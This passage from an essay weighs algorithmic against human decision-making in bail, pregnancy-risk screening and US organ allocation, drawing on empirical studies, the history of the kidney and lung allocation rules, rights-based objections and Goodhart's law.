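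This helps defenders of human decisions more than the general complaint that metrics are contestable, because it identifies a way a study can exaggerate AI's advantage in skill. But patients as a group would still be better off with one consistent level of caution, whatever the relative harm of the two errors. Leaving the decision to doctors therefore makes patients worse off if the doctors were only following their own habits, though there may be no loss if they were following the wishes of patients who wanted different amounts of caution. It is hard to defend bail decisions this way, since defendants don't choose a strict or a lenient judge.

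Feng and colleagues tested each doctor separately instead of pooling them. They used records from a free health-check programme for couples in China planning a pregnancy, and focused on 584 doctors who had each assessed more than 300 couples. For each doctor, they estimated the rate of false alarms and the share of risky pregnancies caught. These estimates are uncertain because a doctor may have had a lucky or unlucky run of patients. Under their stricter test, the algorithm could replace a doctor only if one of its settings beat every plausible pair of rates for that doctor.

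The algorithm passed this test against 175 of the 584 doctors, or 30 percent. Under a less demanding test it outperformed 46.1 percent of them. When it replaced those doctors and the rest kept their own cases, the share of risky pregnancies caught rose by 46.6 percent and the rate of false alarms fell by 10.1 percent, compared with the doctors working alone. Some of the doctors who kept their cases were probably better than the algorithm, while others had seen too few patients to tell.

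To get this result, Feng and colleagues had to assume that each doctor weighs a missed risk against a false alarm in the same way for every patient. They show that without that assumption, some set of aims could justify any pair of error rates. Rambachan found the same problem with judges. The records may also make good doctors look worse than they are. If a doctor's warning leads a couple to get treatment that prevents the problem, the pregnancy goes well and the warning counts as a false alarm.

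The New York bail study passes part of this test. Kleinberg and colleagues compared their algorithm with each of the 25 judges who had the most cases, and it dominated them all. Differences between lenient and strict judges therefore can't explain its whole lead. But Feng and colleagues point out that the same illusion can arise within one person's decisions. A judge who is strict on some days and lenient on others will look worse at prediction than he is, though defendants may reasonably object to that inconsistency too.

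### When the algorithm does worse

The formula does not assume that AI decides better than people, and in one careful trial AI did worse. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, studied bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges chose between demanding cash bail and releasing the defendant without payment. In randomly selected cases, the judges also saw the recommendation of a risk tool, the Public Safety Assessment. Because these cases were chosen at random, the researchers could compare the judges with the tool without guessing how every jailed defendant would have behaved.

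Judges disagreed with the tool in just over 30 percent of cases, and the tool was usually harsher. In cases where the judges did not see its advice, the tool recommended cash bail for 195 defendants whom they released without payment, and release without payment for only 89 on whom they imposed cash bail. If the tool had decided alone, it would have made more errors than the judges did in classifying who would miss court and who would commit a new violent crime. It would have demanded bail from too many people who posed no problem. A large language model also did worse than the judges.

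For this court and these tools, the evidence rebuts the claim that people lose by leaving bail to judges. Defenders of the judges can cite a trial for that result without arguing that metrics are contestable. But the result also depends on a contestable metric, the misclassification rate, which counts a needless demand for bail and a mistaken release as equally bad. The tool's recommendation reflects how much misbehaviour the county is willing to tolerate, so some of its harshness may come from a stricter aim and not from worse prediction. Someone who thinks one violent crime is far worse than one needless demand for cash might rank the tool and the judges differently.

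It is hard to tell from the trial what a better algorithm could do, or from the New York simulation what existing tools achieve. *Man and machine* reports that the tools courts have tried so far have changed judges' bail and sentencing decisions only a little, if at all. A city that wants to know what it loses by keeping its judges has to compare them with a system it could actually use.

### Rights as limits on weighing

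Some people object to adding up outcomes at all. They may hold that a defendant has a right to a human decision, and that no gain in other outcomes can outweigh it, whereas a large enough gain could outweigh even a heavily weighted good. The philosopher Robert Nozick called such rights side constraints, meaning limits on what people may do to someone even when doing it would produce better results overall. For someone who holds this view, the figure of 0.11 is irrelevant, because no number of avoided detentions could justify denying a defendant a human judge.

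This position is consistent, but it does not make the harm smaller. Another 110 of every 1,000 defendants still go to jail, according to the New York figures. A person who relies on the right has to say that the city should accept this, much as an opponent of torture may accept that refusing to torture will sometimes lead to deaths. She does not need to argue that the metric is contestable, because she would keep the judge even if everyone agreed on it.

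Bail is also a difficult case for her view. Side constraints are most persuasive when the only choice is between wronging someone and allowing a harm to happen. Here the state itself causes the harm by jailing the additional defendants. They can claim a right not to be jailed unnecessarily, which is at least as familiar as a right to a human decision. As Ludwig and colleagues note, people still debate whether courts should detain anyone before trial. If both claims are rights, the city cannot decide which one to respect just by holding that rights should not be weighed.

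Many people who believe in rights hold a more moderate view, on which a right gives way when enough is at stake. They still need an estimate of the cost, to compare with the number of extra detentions they would consider too many, however much a hearing is worth. Ludwig and colleagues use a figure of 20,000 bail hearings a year in New York. If the older detention rates still held, the judges and the algorithm would differ by 2,200 people jailed each year.

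## Could people choose the metric and leave the individual decisions to AI?

Judges, doctors and committees also trade one outcome against another, but they seldom say how. The gap between New York's strict and lenient bail judges suggests that judges don't all weigh the outcomes the same way. Critics therefore accuse people who defend human decisions of a double standard. They argue that if a contestable aim discredits AI's record, it discredits the human record too, because nobody can call a judge's decisions good without some view of what those decisions should achieve.

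Critics can add that the defenders' argument would also count against almost all evidence-based policy, because such policy relies on outcomes that somebody chose. A health service that adopts a blood-pressure drug because a trial showed it prevents strokes has decided that the strokes matter more than the dizziness the drug causes. A city that builds a roundabout to prevent injuries has decided that the injuries matter more than the land and money. Other people could weigh these things differently, but hardly anyone thinks the health service should therefore ignore the drug trial.

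So defenders of human decisions can't dismiss a measured gap just because someone chose the measure. They can still say that a lead on one measure doesn't show which decision is better overall, as long as they say the same about judges and roundabouts. To justify keeping a decision human, they also need to name something that people do and a system built around a metric doesn't.

Solove and Matsumi use the name "Awful Human Argument" for the usual case against human decision-makers, which is that people decide badly, so machines will decide better. They accept that people often decide badly, but think human and machine decisions differ in kind rather than quality. Defenders of human decision-making usually point to three differences: people can weigh something new in the case before them, give reasons, and be held to account.

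### What human deciders can add

Software that applies fixed rules can produce absurd results when a case doesn't fit its categories. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes a system that assessed whether sick people qualified for a state-paid caregiver, partly by asking about foot problems. An assessor recorded that one person had no foot problems because that person was an amputee. Anyone free to consider the purpose of the question would have seen that someone without a foot may need more help.

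Having a human assessor was not enough, though, because the assessor also needed the freedom to depart from the form and the judgement to do it well. The evidence on judgement is discouraging, since most of the bail judges who overrode risk scores did worse than the scores. Newer software is also less rigid than a form. A language model can read a defendant's letter explaining that he missed court because his daughter was in hospital. The defenders' answer is therefore weak where a case merely contains an unrecorded fact, but stronger where the case raises a question of value that nobody considered when setting the weights.

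The chapter quotes the legal scholar Katherine Strandburg, who argues that institutions demand reasons precisely because human decision-makers are inscrutable and prone to bias. A judge's stated reasons give the losing party something to check and dispute, even though nobody expects them to describe accurately what went on in her head. An agency that uses AI could do the same by publishing its weights and showing each person how the system reached their score. Human rule-makers often provide less. The chapter cites research by Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang on American housing authorities, which put veterans ahead of households with especially heavy rents. The officials may have wanted this, but they rarely explained why, and their reasons are hard to work out afterwards.

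Accountability is a more serious problem for automation, because people can hide behind software. Over twenty years, British courts convicted hundreds of postmasters of theft or fraud on evidence from a faulty computer system. But people can also escape blame when there is no agreed standard to hold them to. In the United States, a computer ranks the possible recipients for each donated organ, and the organizations that recover organs are supposed to follow the ranking. Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network* reports that they skipped patients in 19 percent of transplants from deceased donors in 2024. According to the *New York Times*, they did so partly out of favouritism and convenience. Officials could count the skipped patients only because there was a written ranking to check against.

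Inconsistency in human decisions weakens all three answers. The chapter, following Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, distinguishes two kinds of arbitrary decision. An institution can apply its rules haphazardly, so that similar people get different results, or it can apply a pointless rule consistently, like a coach who always picks runners by the colour of their shoes. Software fixes only the first problem. Solove and Matsumi reply that inconsistency has virtues. A prejudice held by one judge in ten affects about a tenth of defendants, while the same prejudice in a program used statewide affects them all. Varied decisions may also reflect unresolved disagreement in society.

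This is a good reason to be careful with a single national system, particularly in hiring, where an applicant whom one employer rejects can try another. The reason is weaker for a defendant, who can't choose his judge. Officials can also find and correct a prejudice more easily in one program than in hundreds of judges.

### Dividing the work

These answers suggest a compromise in which people choose the aims in public and AI applies them to individual cases. People would still answer the moral question, but once for everybody instead of case by case. A city could decide bail this way.

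1. List the outcomes. The city council hears from victims, defendants, police and employers, and might list missed court dates, violent crimes, days in jail and the jobs that people lose while they are there.
2. Set weights and limits. The council decides how many days in jail are as bad as one missed date, and rules some things out at any price, such as jailing anyone before trial for a petty offence.
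3. Test the rules on past cases. Officials see whom the system would have jailed, and read the files where the result looks wrong.
4. Publish the rules and the test results, and show each defendant his own score.
5. Hear appeals. A person can overturn a decision, but has to record why.
6. Revise the rules on a fixed date, using the record of appeals.

People who believe in rights can use limits to protect those rights, except for a right to a human decision.

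The second step could surprise the council. Suppose a defendant has a 60 percent chance of missing court, and would otherwise wait 60 days in jail for his trial. If missed dates were the only reason to jail him, and D is the number of days in jail that are as bad as one missed date, jailing him would be worthwhile only if

0.6 × D > 60,

which means that D must be more than 100. Few council members would vote openly for the principle that one missed court date is worse than three months in jail. Yet a judge who jails such a defendant only to make sure he comes to court is already acting on it. Once the weight is in writing, the council has to defend it or change it.

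*When is automated decision making legitimate?* distinguishes software that applies rules people wrote, software that imitates past human decisions, and software that learns whatever best predicts a target. The compromise combines the first and third. AI predicts what will happen to each defendant, and written weights turn the predictions into a decision. Imitating past decisions would defeat the purpose, because it would copy the judges' weights without anyone having chosen them. Even written rules leave gaps, and the chapter cites the legal scholar Danielle Citron's warning that programmers given a vague policy may fill in the details themselves, making policy without the authority to do so.

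Appeals also work only if people know that something has gone wrong. In a December 2025 letter, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA, 2025), which oversees organ allocation in the United States, described four heart patients whose records were set to accept only donors aged 98 or 99, which effectively guaranteed that they would get no offers. The patients could hardly have appealed, because they didn't know they were missing offers. An audit found the mistake.

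### How Americans rewrote the rules for kidneys

The best-documented attempt to choose such rules in public is the replacement of the American system for allocating kidneys. David Robinson tells its history in *Voices in the Code* (Russell Sage Foundation, 2022). The new system consists mostly of rules that people wrote, but it also uses some statistical predictions, such as how long a donated kidney will last. It is therefore evidence about whether people can choose aims together, not about how well AI would apply them.

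The old system for allocating donated kidneys was complicated and wasteful. It often gave a young donor's kidney to a much older patient, and an old kidney to a young patient who would later need another. Between 2004 and 2014, patients, surgeons, other clinicians, data scientists, public officials and advocates worked on the new rules. Robinson explained in a December 2020 talk for the research institute Data & Society that patients, donors and their families must hold at least a quarter of the seats on the board that approves such rules.

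An early proposal would have given each kidney to whoever would gain the most years of life from it. Clive Grawe, a 54-year-old traffic engineer with an inherited kidney disease, objected at a public meeting in Dallas in February 2007. He had delayed his need for a transplant by looking after himself, and the proposal would penalize him for being older when he needed one. His daughters, who had inherited the disease, would face the same penalty. A simulation showed that patients in their twenties would receive three times their existing share of transplants, while the share going to people over 50 would fall by about half. The committees dropped the proposal.

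The next plan reserved the best 20 percent of kidneys for the patients likely to live longest, and matched the rest to patients close to the donor's age. The government objected that this broke the law against age discrimination, according to Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020). The final version dropped age-matching for the other 80 percent and relied mostly on waiting time. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which makes the national rules, opened its *Proposal to Substantially Revise the National Kidney Allocation System* (2012) to public comment for twelve weeks late that year. The new rules took effect on 4 December 2014.

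The old system counted waiting time from the day a patient joined the list, which favored people whose doctors had listed them early. The new one counts from the day a patient starts to need dialysis, a change that mattered a great deal to patients with poor access to healthcare. After the change, the gap between racial groups in the monthly chance of a transplant narrowed greatly.

Here people outside the technical professions helped settle a question of value, and they turned down a policy that would have gained more years of life. Some still disagreed at the end, and Robinson describes the result as "earned, mutual acquiescence" among people worn down by years of argument. He also mentions conditions that would be hard to reproduce elsewhere. Dialysis patients spend about 12 hours a week in clinics, a few of the activists had a doctor who was helping to make the policy, and an independent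 group of analysts gave everyone the same simulations to argue about. Bail defendants have no comparable organization or standing, and many voters have little sympathy for them.

The process also took about ten years, during which patients kept receiving kidneys under rules that nearly everyone considered wasteful. A city that waited for its residents to settle the weights before letting AI decide anything could lose much of the benefit it hoped for.

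### New rules for kidneys and lungs

OPTN has since tried again to replace the kidney rules, this time with a single score that adds up points for each consideration. According to OPTN (2025), a committee identified 10 attributes across five goals, and in 2021 it asked the transplant community to rank their importance. The committee also had better tools than its predecessors. Pivo, Alcorn and colleagues (2025), in *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy*, cut the time needed to simulate a year of transplants from more than six hours to about 15 seconds. This let them test thousands of policies, and they built a website where committee members could explore the results.

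Faster simulations did not help people agree sooner. One commenter on OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025* (2025) remarked that the new score looked much like the life-years plan the community had rejected years before. Another, who was waiting for a transplant, begged the committee to get on with it. HRSA's *Modernization in Action* (2025) explains that the government stopped all new work on such scores in July 2025 so that OPTN could first deal with organizations that were skipping patients on the existing lists.

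Lungs were already allocated using a score of this kind, introduced in 2023. In a study reported by ConsultantLive, waiting-list outcomes improved significantly afterwards, especially for the sickest patients. But more lungs went to patients out of turn. On 20 November 2025 the OPTN board voted 30 to 2 to raise the weight on what it calls placement efficiency, which favours patients near the donor. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* lists the weights before and after the change.

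| What earns points | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of dying on the waiting list | 25 | 23.6 |
| Expected survival after transplant | 25 | 23.6 |
| Being hard to match (blood type, antibodies, height) | 15 | 14.2 |
| Being a child or a past organ donor | 25 | 23.6 |
| Placement efficiency | 10 | 15 |

These seemingly small changes can reverse a ranking. Suppose two patients are alike except that one is sicker and the other lives closer to the donor. The sicker patient's urgency score is higher by half the available points, but the closer patient gets all the distance points and she gets none. Under the old weights, her urgency advantage is worth 12.5 points and the other patient's distance advantage is worth 10, so she ranks higher. Under the new weights, the advantages are worth 11.8 and 15 points, so she ranks lower.

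The board used an emergency procedure and postponed public comment. According to OPTN's meeting summary (2025), the lung committee, which had held an extra session that same day to meet the deadline, was unanimously uncomfortable with changing the score. Its members noted that fewer organs were already going out of turn, and their modelling linked any weight above 15 percent to more deaths on the waiting list. In February 2026 the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) and 17 other patient groups protested that the board had overridden unanimous expert advice. That claim is a little too strong, because the committee also voted 9 to 0, with three abstentions, that 15 percent and a revised distance scale would be the most responsible choice if the board insisted on acting.

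The new weights took effect in May 2026 and will lapse after twelve months unless the board adopts or replaces them. The Lung Transplant Foundation says nearly 350 people used its website to comment before the 3 July deadline.

The compromise worked badly here. The board changed how much a patient's urgency counts, partly to make organizations follow the list, and patients had no say beforehand. But patients could see exactly which weight had changed and who had voted for it. If surgeons across the country had instead quietly begun to prefer nearby patients, nobody would have had a number to object to.

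### Aims that people discover through cases

Many people don't know what they value until a case forces them to choose. Maximizing years of life sounded reasonable to many of the people designing the kidney allocation rules until Grawe described what it would do to him. If people have to set a metric's weights before they see the cases, the weights may leave out values they would only have recognized later.

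Supporters of the compromise can answer that Grawe spoke before the rules took effect, and that the committees listened. Testing on past cases lets the rule-makers consider many people like Grawe at once, and appeals bring in people the tests missed. By contrast, a judge who learns something from a case may not pass it on to anyone else.

That answer is good but incomplete, as organ allocation shows. In the thousands of pages that Robinson read about the kidney rules, participants hardly discussed where patients lived, although location affected patients' chances more than any other factor that was not supposed to matter. In November 2017 Miriam Holman, a New Yorker who urgently needed a lung, sued because a lung from a nearby donor in New Jersey could go to someone farther away in that state. In less than a week, her lawsuit led the network to replace its lung zones with circles around the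 donor's hospital, which a decade of meetings had not achieved. There should be a way for such cases to change the rules, and that is easier to provide where thousands of similar cases arise every year.

Some decisions also depend on the whole set of people chosen. Solove and Matsumi point out that a college wants some consistency in admissions but also "some swerves for special cases", and a balance of interests in each class. A college could set targets for the whole class, but it could hardly list in advance every unusual experience it would value in an applicant.

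### When people aim at the score

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure becomes a worse guide once people start to steer by it. This can happen even if nobody cheats. Suppose each case's score M is its true value G plus a random error N, with both measured from their averages, independent of each other and spread in a bell curve. Among cases with a score of m, the average true value is

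m × σ²(G) / (σ²(G) + σ²(N)),

where σ² is the variance, a measure of spread. If errors vary as much as true values do, the cases that score highest are on average only half as good as they look. A system that picks them will deliver about half the promised benefit. Picking the highest scores is still the best policy in this example, so the effect is a reason to expect less from AI but not to go back to a worse guide.

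The greater danger is that people will change their behaviour to earn points. When the kidney system counted waiting time from the day of listing, well-informed patients had a reason to join early, so time on the list became a poorer sign of how long someone had been seriously ill. Federal law also lets patients register in several regions. Those who can pay for repeated tests and reach a distant hospital quickly can improve their chances, as Steve Jobs did by going to Tennessee.

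The remedy for the first problem was to use the start of dialysis, a date that patients can't easily move. Designers can also track a second measure that awards no points, and investigate when the two diverge. None of this works perfectly, and publishing the weights makes them easier to exploit. But keeping decisions human doesn't remove the problem, because institutions score people too. Hospitals that accept difficult kidneys worry about the effect on their published survival figures, and the University of Arkansas asked OPTN for ratings that account for the extra risk. When the number of lungs going out of turn fell in 2025, board members wondered whether the improvement would last once officials stopped watching.

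Bail decisions are harder to game than most, because a defendant can't erase the court dates he has already missed. An essay or a job application is much easier to tailor to a known formula.

### Who chooses, and what they can count

Experts can also make a value judgement without noticing, or while appearing only to apply medicine. Transplant doctors once gave great weight to matching certain proteins between donor and patient. Because the proteins are partly correlated with race and most donors were white, this tended to disadvantage Black patients, who have kidney failure at about three times the rate of white people. Robinson says the benefit of a partial match was uncertain, and that doctors were tempted to rely on it because it spared them an ethical judgement about who should come first. Many of the people who pressed for matching to count less were Black doctors and nurses.

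Another choice of this kind remained in place through the decade of debate. Laboratories used a formula that rated Black patients' kidney function about 16 to 18 percent higher than that of other patients with the same test results, so their disease looked less severe than it was. Medical societies recommended a formula without race in 2021, and OPTN later restored waiting time that Black patients had lost, ConsultantLive reports.

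Supporters of the compromise have to concede that publishing a formula is not enough. OPTN discloses almost everything, but Robinson still had to talk to insiders to understand it. Patients need seats on the committee, analysts who work for everyone, and a limit on how long an emergency vote can replace public comment. Leaving decisions to individual doctors wouldn't have prevented either mistake, because doctors themselves used the protein tests and the kidney formula.

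Even an open committee may favour whatever is easy to count. Solove and Matsumi cite the legal scholar Laurence Tribe's warning that "readily quantifiable variables" could dwarf those that are harder to measure. For example, the distance between two hospitals can be measured more exactly than how much breathlessness limits a patient's life. Law school rankings illustrate the same danger, since they put very different kinds of school in a single list.

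Committees can give a hard-to-measure outcome a rough number, on the grounds that this is closer to the truth than zero. They can also protect the outcome with a limit, or leave some of the decisions to people who can observe it directly. But people who are free to consider everything may consider the wrong things. In the early 1960s Belding Scribner, a doctor in Washington State, had four dialysis machines and far more patients who would die without dialysis. He let a committee of laypeople choose among those whom doctors had judged medically suitable. Although no formula kept the committee from considering patients' other qualities, it seems to have rewarded respectability, favouring men who earned an income and had families to support.

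### What would stay with people?

The compromise would let AI take over many decisions that come up often, have outcomes someone can check, and serve aims people can state beforehand. Ranking patients for an organ is one example. Bail could be another, at least for defendants at very low or very high risk, if a legislature were willing to set the weights and hear appeals.

People would still choose the outcomes, weights and limits, even if an AI system could one day accurately predict which weights the public would choose after a long debate. Robinson found that participants formed their opinions as they listened to one another and came to accept the process as legitimate. Predicting the public's choice would not give the losing side the same reason to accept it.

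People would also decide appeals that raise something the rules left out. Most appeals probably won't do this, and AI could check those that only dispute a fact. The people who hear the rest would need to handle enough ordinary cases to stay familiar with the work. If the city automated all of those, it couldn't expect these people to judge the exceptions well.

People would still make some decisions themselves because they can't usefully write down the aims in advance. A governor considering a pardon has few similar cases to test a rule on, and mercy that follows a published formula is hard to tell apart from an ordinary sentencing rule. Much of sentencing has the same problem. A legislature can say how much the risk of reoffending should count, but how much blame a person deserves may depend on details that nobody thought to give a weight.

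A patient would choose between cancer treatments herself, rather than leaving the choice to a committee or her doctor, and AI would rank the options by what she says she values. Finally, the compromise would not satisfy people who think that only someone who could stand trial should judge a defendant. They object to AI making the decision, and would still object if the public had agreed on every weight in the metric.
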